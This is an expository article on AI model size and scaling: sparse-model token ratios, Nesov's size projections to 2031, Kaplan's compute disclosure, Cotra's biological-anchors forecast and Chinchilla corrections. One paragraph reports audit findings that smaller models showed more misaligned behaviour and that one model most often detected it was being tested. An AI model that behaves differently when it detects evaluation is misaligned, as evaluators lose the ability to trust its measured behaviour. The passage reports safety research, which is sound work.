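DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, which is close to Chinchilla's ratio, and on 400 per active parameter, which is 20 times that ratio. Whether it counts as overtrained therefore depends on which parameters are counted, and the same is true of other sparse models. The token counts in the table are from Epoch AI, and the one for Grok-1 is speculative.

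| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 314 billion | 79 billion | 6.2 trillion | 20 | 79 |
| DBRX | 132 billion | 36 billion | 12 trillion | 91 | 333 |
| Hunyuan-Large | 389 billion | 52 billion | 7 trillion | 18 | 135 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 22 | 400 |
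| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 475 |

Four of the five models look close to compute-optimal when measured by total parameters, largely by coincidence. Chinchilla's rule balances the benefit of more parameters against that of more data when both draw on the same compute budget. Extra experts that a token doesn't use add almost nothing to training compute, so developers can add them without cutting data. If DeepSeek had doubled the number of experts and kept eight active, the ratio of training tokens to total parameters would have halved to about 11 with almost no change in compute, but the model would not have been undertrained.

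The active parameter count gives the correct compute but understates how much the model can learn. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would be heavily overtrained at 400 tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3 has far more parameters in which to store what it learns, so it benefits from more data for longer. The formulas above suggest that 18x sparsity raises the best ratio of tokens to active parameters roughly two- to sixfold. If the best dense ratio is 20 to 40, the best ratio for DeepSeek-V3 would be between 40 and 240. The model is then probably overtrained, but by a factor of about 2 to 10 instead of the 10 to 20 that the dense rule suggests.

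### Dense-equivalent size

A mixture-of-experts model could be compared fairly with dense models using a single number, the size of the dense model that reaches the same loss on the same data. An informal rule estimates this size as the geometric mean of the total and active parameter counts, which is the square root of their product. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives about 160 billion.

The geometric-mean rule has a mixed record. Tian and colleagues cite DeepSeekMoE, an earlier model with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, which performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. The rule gives 6.7 billion. Their own test model matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, but the rule gives only 3.9 billion. The rule also leaves out expert size and training compute, both of which they found to matter.

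Their alternative is to multiply the active count by the compute gain. For DeepSeek-V3's design, their formula gives a gain of 5.4 at 10²¹ FLOP and about 12 at the compute DeepSeek used, so the dense-equivalent size is about 200 billion or 440 billion parameters, respectively. The higher estimate requires extrapolating to more than 600 times the compute of their test model. It has some support, since DeepSeek reports that the model outperformed the other open models of the time, including Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model trained on about as many tokens. But DeepSeek may also have had better data and training methods.

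By these estimates, DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 34 to 94 tokens per dense-equivalent parameter, which is between compute-optimal and moderately overtrained. The equivalent size also depends on the task. In Li's tests of obscure facts, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters did. Abnar and colleagues cite a study in which adding experts kept improving memorization but eventually stopped helping with reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 may therefore be equivalent to a much larger dense model when recalling facts than when solving hard problems.

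## What limits model size now, and projections to 2031

Three things now limit the size of the largest models. The chips that serve a model have to hold it in memory and read it fast enough, the developer needs enough compute to pretrain it, and training needs enough text that the model hasn't already seen. In 2026 Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, used these limits to project model size for each year from 2023 to 2031. His projection rises from 10 trillion total parameters in 2026 to 1.4 quadrillion in 2031. The memory calculation is fairly solid, but the compute estimates now look too high for at least one company.

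### Memory and token speed

Nvidia sells groups of chips joined by links so fast that they work almost like one large chip. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. A GB200 rack joins 72 newer chips and has about 14 terabytes. In a sparse model, tokens travel to different experts in every layer, so Nesov assumes that all of a layer's experts must be in one group. If a model is too big for one group, the developer can build a pipeline, which puts the early layers in one rack and the later layers in the next, and passes each token through the racks in turn.

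A longer pipeline can hold a bigger model, but it is slower because each token has to pass through every rack. Nesov sets the speed at 80 tokens per second for each user. Models can predict a few tokens ahead and check them in a single pass, which Nesov assumes triples the speed. One pass through the pipeline can therefore take at most 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds.

Most of that time goes on reading memory. Half of each rack's memory holds parameters, and the other half holds the cache, a record of the conversations that the model is working on. On each pass a rack reads all of its parameters. In a pipeline of N racks it reads only 1/N of its cache, because the other conversations are at other racks at that moment. If a rack takes time T to read its entire memory, a pass takes N × T/2 for the parameters and T/2 for the cache, so

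(N + 1) × T/2 ≤ 37.5 milliseconds.

A GB200 rack takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, which allows two racks. An H100 server takes 20 milliseconds, which also allows two servers. The GB300, a later version of the GB200, has 50% more memory but reads it no faster, so it takes 36 milliseconds, which allows only one rack.

Nesov assumes each parameter takes up half a byte. Since parameters also fill half the memory, the maximum number of parameters equals the pipeline's memory in bytes. That is about 1.3 trillion for two H100 servers and 27 trillion for two GB200 racks, a twentyfold increase in one generation of hardware.

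The limit helps explain the disclosed sizes of Kimi K2, Qwen3-Max and MAI-Thinking-1, which all have about 1 trillion total parameters, roughly what the older servers can hold. Nesov thinks Chinese developers fill those servers with experts because they lack the compute to train or run models with more active parameters.

But the limit is soft. At 40 tokens per second, a developer could serve a 69-trillion-parameter model on five GB200 racks. DeepSeek already spreads each layer's experts over many servers, which Nesov's model rules out, though Nesov doubts it would work well for the largest models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too big for two H100 servers but still runs at about 60 tokens per second, so Moonshot AI probably uses either newer racks or a design like DeepSeek's.

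The cache may also need much less than half the memory. The cache for a million tokens took more than 130 terabytes in 2022 and takes 890 megabytes in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, according to three.dev's *How the memory for a million tokens shrank 150,000 times* (2026). A smaller cache would raise Nesov's limit only moderately, because the parameters still have to be read. Even with no cache, GB200 racks could read about 43 trillion parameters in the time available, compared with 27 trillion in Nesov's estimate.

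A company also needs enough racks for all its users. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* suggested that xAI might be able to serve a 6-trillion-parameter Grok 5 at a reasonable price from early 2026 because it has fewer users than its competitors.

### Compute and data

Nesov estimates pretraining compute from the electrical power a leading company could devote to one run. For 2026 models this was 300 megawatts, enough for 200,000 H100s. They would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40 percent of their peak 8-bit speed.

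Nesov next chooses a number of tokens per active parameter, starting from the ratio of 40 that Meta found for Llama 3 and multiplying it by three for 8x sparsity and by six for 30x. The evidence for those multipliers is mixed, as the section on sparse models explained. At 8x sparsity, and therefore 120 tokens per active parameter, the 2026 budget suits a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters and about 10 trillion in total.

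| Year | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Sparsity | Active parameters | Total parameters | Memory limit on total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8x | 170 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8x | 530 billion | 4.2 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 8x | 900 billion | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8x | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 27 trillion |
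| 2027 | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8x | 3.8 trillion | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 30x | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 8 × 10²⁸ | 30x | 22 trillion | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
| 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 30x | 26 trillion | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 30x | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 2,900 trillion |

The sizes suit each year's compute and data, whether or not the hardware could serve them. A model of the best size for 2024 would have been about three times too big for the servers available that year, which adds a hardware reason to the ones Erdil gave for that year's small models. GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, may have had the same problem. If it had 7.2 trillion parameters, it would have needed five of the servers then available and could have produced at most 44 tokens per second.

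From 2025, the memory limit is well above the best size. Much of the limit's jump in 2028 comes from Nvidia's planned Kyber racks, which have room for a model with 30x sparsity. A reader of Nesov's projections pointed to a report that these racks would be late. Without them, the 2028 limit would be much closer to 83 trillion parameters than to 442 trillion, and the 240-trillion-parameter model wouldn't fit.

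Data becomes scarce in 2027. Nesov assumes that a developer has up to 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. The 2028 model would ideally train on 900 trillion, or 4.5 times that supply. Nesov splits this factor equally between model size and data repetition, so the model is √4.5, or about 2.1, times its ideal size and trains on the same data about 2.1 times. Total compute stays the same.

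This rule strongly affects the later projections. The best model size grows as the square root of compute when data is plentiful, but a growing data shortage raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.75. That is almost the same as Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73 from 2020, though for a different reason. With unlimited data, the 2031 model would have about 370 trillion parameters instead of 1.4 quadrillion. The equal split is also one of the weakest assumptions, since Nesov says the research behind it only vaguely suggests it.

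Growth in size overstates the expected improvement. The 2028 model has 24 times as many total parameters as the 2026 one, but its pretraining compute is only 15 times higher. Nesov guesses that its effective compute (compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) would be about 20 times higher, after allowing for the gain from sparsity and the loss from repeated data. Nesov expects a smaller step from 2028 to 2031, even though size grows sixfold.

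### How much compute Anthropic used

There was little direct evidence about the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in Nesov's projection until December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them considerably less, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread about the disclosure.

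Some public estimates were close. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* put Claude Opus at around 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models.

At 120 tokens per active parameter, 10²⁶ FLOP gives about 370 billion active parameters instead of 1.3 trillion, and 3 trillion total parameters instead of 10 trillion. The lower total is near Li's central estimate of 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5, although Li's interval also includes 10 trillion. Size grows as the square root of compute, so a thirteenfold error in compute produces less than a fourfold error in size.

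Nesov pointed out in backslashN's thread the next day that "most" allows for exceptions, and that the largest models are the most likely exceptions. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP without contradicting Kaplan. The disclosure also covers only one company.

Nesov nevertheless lowered several estimates. The estimate for the Opus 4 models fell from 650 billion active parameters to about 450 billion, and from 120 tokens per active parameter to 60. Nesov now expects Anthropic's next big pretraining run to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, down from 6 × 10²⁷. Part of the change comes from a switch from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which H100s perform half as fast.

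Nesov has not redone the whole projection, but putting the new numbers through the same formulas gives a 2027 model with about 2 trillion active and 16 trillion total parameters, roughly half the original figures. If compute in 2028 is also a quarter of what Nesov projected, and the best token ratio is also halved, the 2028 model would have about 100 trillion total parameters instead of 240 trillion.

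Frontier models could be much smaller if Kaplan is right. Machine Heart's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his judgment that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single run, because algorithms are improving quickly. Compute would still matter, but much of it would go to experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. With Nesov's ratio for 30x sparsity, a run of that size suits a model with about 260 billion active and 8 trillion total parameters. The plausible range for 2028 is therefore about thirtyfold.

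### The case for smaller models

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without making it larger. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, 0.902 to 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scores only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also improved from 130 to about 140 with almost no change in loss.

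GPT-4.5's weakness was partly commercial. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he thinks OpenAI considered it worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI then abandoned the pattern of earlier GPT releases, under which GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, when the leading models were unusually small, as in the two years before.

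These comparisons come mostly from the years when large-scale reinforcement learning was new, and its early gains may have been the easiest. Progress in pretraining has since picked up again. Anthropic's pretraining loss was 0.279 for all three of those Sonnet models, the last of them from February 2025. It fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026, Machine Heart reports. These figures aren't comparable with OpenAI's, since each company measures loss on its own data. Better algorithms may account for much of the drop, so it doesn't prove that the models grew.

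Developers may also have a safety reason to prefer larger models. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models from the same generation, the larger the pretrained model, the rarer or milder its misaligned behavior. Misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to detect that it was being tested. If the pattern is real, training a small model with very heavy reinforcement learning is riskier than reaching the same ability with a larger model.

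Smaller models are also good enough for many customers. Martindale (2026) reports in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-tier models deliver 90 percent of flagship capability at a sixth of the cost. The remaining 10 percent could still be worth a lot on hard problems, so this is a better reason to sell small models than to stop training large ones.

Very large models are also expensive to serve. At $3,000 per million output tokens, Erdil's 100-trillion-parameter version of GPT-4 would cost nearly as much as hiring a person for the same task, even without long reasoning. Nesov estimates that the 240-trillion-parameter model of 2028 would cost only $165 per million output tokens and $33 per million input tokens.

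The two estimates assume different models and hardware. Erdil's enlarged GPT-4 would use about 14 trillion parameters on each token and run on H200 servers, which are far too small for it. Nesov's model uses 7.9 trillion and fits in four racks or fewer. Erdil's figure is therefore weak evidence about a sparse model on 2028 hardware. Serving hardware is also improving quickly. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in the world's capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

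But Nesov's price may be too low. He starts from the $10 that Anthropic charges per million input tokens for Mythos 5, and assumes that Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion active parameters. The 2028 model has six times as many, and Nesov expects new chips to make each operation 1.8 times cheaper, which gives a price of $33 per million input tokens. If Mythos 5 has half as many active parameters as he assumes, the 2028 model is twelve times as large, and the same calculation gives $66 for input and about $330 for output. Customers might pay that for difficult research or engineering, but probably not for most of what they now use AI for.

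### What would settle it by 2028

The most useful evidence would be the compute used in Anthropic's next large pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027. If the run uses more than 10²⁷ FLOP, that would show that Kaplan's "most" left out the runs that determine maximum model size. Even the reduced projection of 100 trillion parameters for 2028 would be very hard to defend if the run uses only about 10²⁶ FLOP.

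Prices will help in estimating active parameters even if companies keep their compute secret. At constant profit margins, a flagship model that still costs $10 per million input tokens in 2028 would probably have at most about twice the active parameters of Mythos 5. A new tier at $30 or more, sold at normal speed, would suggest that active parameters had grown several times over. Prices are weaker evidence of total parameters, but tests like Li's could help. Their intervals are too wide to distinguish 100 trillion parameters from 240 trillion, but narrow enough to distinguish either from 8 trillion, if the tests still work on models far larger than those used to calibrate them.

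Delivery of the Kyber racks is a weaker test, because developers could use the extra memory to serve smaller models to more people. But if Nvidia doesn't deliver the racks in large numbers by 2028, models with hundreds of trillions of parameters will be slow or expensive.

An open model with more than a trillion active parameters would be strong evidence for renewed growth in model size, since the companies that publish sizes mostly have less compute than the leading American ones. If the largest open models still have 50 to 100 billion active parameters in 2028, that would be weaker evidence against it, because it could simply reflect their developers' smaller budgets.

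## Timeline forecasts anchored on the brain

Nesov projected how large developers will make their models. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) instead used the human brain to estimate how large a human-level model would have to be, then estimated when developers could afford to train it. TAI, or transformative AI, here means AI that makes the economy grow about ten times faster. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay about the report, the report put the chance of such AI at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

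The forecast combines six anchors. Three of them, the neural-network anchors, share the same model size and carry 65 percent of the weight.

### From the brain to 300 trillion parameters

Cotra estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. To allow for the state of AI methods in 2020, she puts a transformative model at ten times that, or 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of work a person does in one second, however long the machine takes to do it. For a language model, that amount is three or four words of text.

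Cotra then converted computing rate into a parameter count using a ratio of FLOP per parameter per subjective second. Typical neural networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and Cotra expected 0.1 to 10 such passes per subjective second. The second range comes from comparisons with people, whose synapses fire roughly 0.1 to 2 times per second and who speak about 2.5 words per second. Multiplying the ranges gives a ratio of 0.1 to 1,000, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra's central estimate uses a ratio of about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ (300 trillion) parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has.

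Cotra knew that the ratio of computation to parameters was only a pattern among existing models. The chess computer Deep Blue did a lot of computation with few learned parameters, while Google's GShard, a mixture-of-experts model, used only a small fraction of its parameters on each pass. Cotra thought developers would prefer to raise computation per parameter, because a model with fewer parameters needs less data, but sparse models lowered it.

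### The training formula

The compute needed for training is

F × H × K·P^α.

F is the model's computing rate, 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points the model needs to train on. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds in each data point, or roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A model that predicts text gets feedback after every token, while someone running a company may wait months or years for it.

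| Horizon | Range of H | Median H | Median training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Long | 8.8 hours to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ |

For the data, Cotra drew largely on Kaplan and colleagues' work and set α at about 0.8. The median rule gave a model with a trillion parameters about 1.6 × 10¹¹ data points. A model 300 times larger needs 300^0.8, or 96, times as many, which is 1.5 × 10¹³. With the short horizon, the formula then gives 10¹⁶ × 32 × 1.5 × 10¹³, or about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, half of Cotra's median. (The medians come from combining whole probability distributions, so they needn't match this multiplication. For the medium and long horizons they are about 6 and 20 times higher.)

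Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty. The case for a long horizon was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that evolution selected for over generations lasting months or years. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that using a task's natural horizon will tend to overestimate compute, because developers can do most of the training on short tasks and add a little on long ones. Language models are already trained this way, with feedback on every token in pretraining and over longer stretches in later reinforcement learning. The post also argues that people probably can't measure H well enough to improve on Cotra's broad ranges.

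### The Chinchilla correction

Chinchilla's rule replaces K·P^α with about 20P. At 300 trillion parameters, that is 6 × 10¹⁵ data points, 400 times as many as under the old rule, which gave one data point per 20 parameters. F and H don't change, so the compute requirement also rises 400-fold.

Most of that increase is already present at a trillion parameters, where the new rule requires about 126 times as much data as the old one. Raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1 adds only another factor of 3.1 between a trillion and 300 trillion parameters.

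This explains why early estimates of the correction differed so much. In the comments on nostalgebraist's 2022 link post for the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton calculated that models 100,000 times larger than current ones would need ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated. His figure reflects only the change in the exponent, since 100,000^0.2 is 10. Hilton expected this to delay the forecast by a few years, to the extent that one trusts the neural-network anchors. Another forum commenter changed both the exponent and the constant in a replica of Cotra's model and found that the median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 300-fold. The 5th percentile rose by about 2 orders of magnitude and the 95th by about 3.5.

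The corrected amount of data may not exist. If the data points were tokens of text, 6 × 10¹⁵ of them would be 30 times the 200 trillion unique tokens that Nesov assumes a developer can collect.

### Should a better recipe delay the forecast?

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 scenario had been roughly right about dense models, replied to Hilton that Chinchilla should shorten timelines because it showed developers how to reach a given level of performance with less compute. He said the right response, in Cotra's terms, was to lower the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs.

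nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, answered that Chinchilla ought to shorten actual timelines but lengthens Cotra's. The forecast fixes the parameter count in advance, at the size of a model that costs about as much to run as the brain. Its date is therefore the date on which developers can train a "sufficiently expensive model", and it makes no difference how good that model has become. Any discovery that calls for more data per parameter pushes the date back, even if it makes every model better. nostalgebraist added that Cotra's range for α had been broad enough to include 1, so the result was less of a surprise to the forecast than it first seemed.

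Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected version of the Chinchilla loss formula shows how much the two readings differ. Suppose a developer trained a 300-trillion-parameter model on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, as the old rule specified. By the formula, a model with 5 trillion parameters trained on 75 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with about a twelfth of the compute. Following Chinchilla therefore takes 400 times as much compute if model size is held fixed, but only about a twelfth as much if loss is held fixed. These figures extrapolate far beyond the models the formula was fitted to, but there is little doubt that reaching the same loss would take less compute.

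Hilton thought the shortening effect was real but much smaller than Kokotajlo suggested. Cotra had already assumed that algorithms would improve, so Chinchilla should bring the date forward only if it was a bigger improvement than expected. Hilton didn't think it came close to several years' worth of progress.

If evolution struck roughly the best balance between the brain's size and its experience, then a brain-sized model is the right target, and the Chinchilla scaling laws imply that training one takes more data than Cotra estimated. But to double its experience, an animal has to live longer or have a longer childhood, and it may die before it reproduces, whereas a bigger brain mostly requires more energy. Evolution may therefore have made brains much larger than a developer would make a model, and a smaller model trained on more data could match them. However, people choose what to learn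 from and spend years on carefully selected material, so they may get more out of each data point than a model does. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the brain's size is weak evidence about the size a model needs.

Cotra's *two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) took the model's size as given, so it treated the Chinchilla result as a reason to expect higher data needs. The median date still moved from about 2050 to 2040, mainly because Cotra now thought that automating most AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that a smaller model could do this after learning mostly from short tasks. Going from the medium to the short horizon cuts the median requirement 3,000-fold, which more than cancels the 400-fold increase from Chinchilla. Cotra had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, by nearly a factor of ten.

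### Dewey's upper bound

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021), by Daniel Dewey, uses the brain to estimate an upper bound on the size of model needed to match what a person does in one second. Dewey takes a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP for a second of brain activity and assumes 10 FLOP per parameter, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters. Dewey also assumes that evolution has trained the brain as far as its size allows on every task. A developer who stops training earlier to save compute needs a model about twice as large for the same loss, so the bound becomes 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters.

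Dewey expected many abilities to need far less, since most tasks probably use a small part of the brain. A capable small model is therefore consistent with Dewey's estimate but counts against Cotra's.

In mid-2022 Dewey added a note that the analysis didn't account for Chinchilla and that Chinchilla's effect on it was unchecked. For language, at 20 tokens per parameter, the two ends of the range need 4 × 10¹³ and 4 × 10¹⁷ tokens, and about 5 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Dewey had allowed for 10¹² to 10²⁶ data points, because some tasks give much less feedback than text does, and expected future training runs to reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁴ FLOP. Chinchilla therefore doesn't change the main conclusion that such runs have a reasonable chance of matching human abilities on most tasks.

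### Capable models far below the anchor

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion total parameters are about a hundredth of Cotra's central estimate, and its 104 billion active parameters are about a three-thousandth. Kimi K3 uses about 10¹² FLOP per subjective second of text (about five tokens), a ten-thousandth of the anchor's 10¹⁶.

Sparsity also pushed the ratio of computation to parameters below Cotra's range, which began at 1 FLOP per parameter per pass. Kimi K3 performs about 0.07. For a sparse model, P in the formula could mean total or active parameters, which give very different data requirements.

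Meanwhile, the models became much more capable. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds, was progressing through those that take hours, and was close to doing those that take a full day. These results come from METR, which evaluates AI models. Developers achieved this while the largest disclosed active parameter count stayed below PaLM's 540 billion.

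None of this proves that a transformative model can be small, because by Cotra's standard nobody has built one yet. Reasoning also lets a small model use more compute on a problem. Kimi K3 could use 10¹⁶ FLOP on one subjective second's worth of work by writing about 48,000 tokens, though that is far more reasoning than a few words should need. Total parameter counts could also reach the anchor, since Nesov's original projection has 240 trillion for 2028. But that model would use only 7.9 trillion of them on each token, and its computing rate would still be about a hundredth of Cotra's figure. The anchor gave little guidance about what models of a given size would be able to do, which was more useful to know in the years since 2020.

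### Why the forecast now looks too late

Alexander puts the current range of expert opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and attributes Cotra's later date mostly to algorithmic progress. The numbers come from John Crox's 2025 update of a model Tom Davidson published in 2023. Davidson's model extends Cotra's approach to include AI that speeds up AI research.

Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but that it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was 3. On a logarithmic scale, the underestimate of algorithmic progress explains about three quarters of the error in the growth rate. Crox compares actual growth of 12-fold with a forecast of 2.5-fold, which attributes more of the error to physical compute and reduces the algorithmic share to about half.

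Cotra acknowledged spending less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of the forecast. The primary source was a 2020 study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, with a halving time of about two and a half years, partly because researchers can't directly optimize for a task that no model can do yet. Alexander thinks Cotra should have assumed faster progress than in the study, because progress is faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found.

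A simple calculation compares how much the growth rate and Chinchilla each affect the forecast year. Effective compute starts at GPT-3's training compute in mid-2020 and grows at a constant rate until it reaches each of Cotra's medians. In the Chinchilla columns, the required compute is multiplied by 400.

| Horizon | 3.6x a year | 3.6x, with Chinchilla | 10.7x a year | 10.7x, with Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
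| Short | 2033 | 2038 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Medium | 2040 | 2044 | 2031 | 2033 |
| Long | 2046 | 2051 | 2034 | 2037 |

The faster growth rate makes the dates 6 to 14 years earlier, while Chinchilla makes them about 2 to 5 years later. Cotra's published median is later than most of these dates, partly because Cotra expected spending growth to slow.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it has the measured growth rates, but Crox also lowered the compute required for full automation. Faster growth alone moved the date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, measured with 2022 algorithms, alone moved it to 2032. Together the changes gave late 2028, and Crox's average across scenarios was 2030. The brain anchors were meant to supply the compute requirement, so a large share of the revision came from abandoning the brain-based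 estimate. Crox's replacement is also shaky, because it rests on a guess that the AI systems of 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks.

### How much of the algorithmic progress is Chinchilla and sparsity?

Chinchilla counts as algorithmic progress because it lowers the compute needed for a given loss. A forecaster who raises Cotra's requirement 400-fold for Chinchilla and also uses a measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore counts the same discovery twice, once to raise the requirement and once to lower it.

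*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is one source for the measured rate. It uses over 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and finds that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Cotra's 1.3-fold is below this interval. Growth in compute still contributed more to the improvement in performance than algorithms did.

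*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates how much of this came from Chinchilla. They assume Chinchilla's law is true and calculate how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule. The two rules perform about equally well at the scales Kaplan and colleagues tested. Chinchilla's rule does better at larger scales, but the compute savings stay below tenfold across much of the range that developers use. Of the innovations they reviewed, the largest contribution came from the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use.

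The corrected loss formula gives similar results. Better proportions would have cut GPT-3's compute by a factor of only about 1.6. At 100 times GPT-3's compute, roughly what the leading developers used in 2023, the saving over Kaplan's rule is fivefold, as calculated earlier. Threefold progress each year for three years gives a 27-fold gain, so Chinchilla could account for up to half of the progress between 2020 and 2023 on a logarithmic scale. The true share is probably lower, because this assumes that developers would otherwise have kept following Kaplan's rule as they scaled up.

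Sparsity came mostly after the period that Ho and colleagues studied. If 30x sparsity is worth six times the compute (the forecasters' figure in the section on sparse models), it adds about a year and a half of progress at the threefold annual rate. Sparsity and Chinchilla's fivefold gain together give a 30-fold gain, which on a logarithmic scale is about half of the 729-fold gain that six years at that rate would produce.

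Overtraining has the opposite effect on these measurements, because the extra training compute makes a model look less efficient than the methods used to build it. For the halved version of Chinchilla, the extra 30 percent of compute cancels about three months of progress.

Developers can correct a bad split between parameters and data only once, and memory and communication requirements limit how sparse models can become. A forecaster who extends the threefold rate into the 2030s therefore assumes that researchers will keep finding other improvements of similar size.

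## Forecasts that assumed Chinchilla-optimal training

Other forecasters started from the Chinchilla formula rather than from the brain. The formula predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. Some forecasters used it to estimate how capable future models would be, and others to estimate when developers would run out of text. Both groups mostly assumed compute-optimal training while developers were moving away from it.

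### The Direct Approach

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published the Direct Approach, which estimated how much training compute a model would need before its writing could pass for a human expert's. They assumed that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is as good at the task as the expert. They applied this to scientific papers because they thought software was most likely to transform the world by automating science.

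*Now THIS is forecasting*, an explanation of the method by another research group, Convergence Analysis, describes it as a game. A judge who already knows how the human and the model write reads a text token by token and has to decide which of them wrote it. The more tokens the judge needs to become 90 percent sure, the better the model.

The loss formula supplies this number. Its constant E is the loss of a perfect predictor of human text, so L − E measures how far a model falls short of one. It is also the average amount of evidence per token, in natural-log units, that separates human text from the model's. Going from even odds to 90 percent means reaching odds of nine to one, which takes ln 9, or 2.2, units of evidence. People need more text than an ideal judge does, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiplied the result by a slowdown factor φ:

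K = φ × 2.2/(L − E).

With Besiroglu and colleagues' later correction to the formula, Chinchilla's L − E is 0.157, and an ideal judge could tell its text from human text after 14 tokens. If φ is 10, a human judge would need ten times as many, which is 140 tokens or about 100 words.

For a paper of 10,000 tokens and the same φ, L − E must fall to 0.0022, about 71 times lower than Chinchilla's. In a compute-optimal model, L − E is proportional to compute to the power −0.178, so this takes about 1.5 × 10³⁴ FLOP with Chinchilla's methods, compared with over 5 × 10³⁶ FLOP using the original constants. The corrected constants therefore give an earlier forecast, as Convergence Analysis also found.

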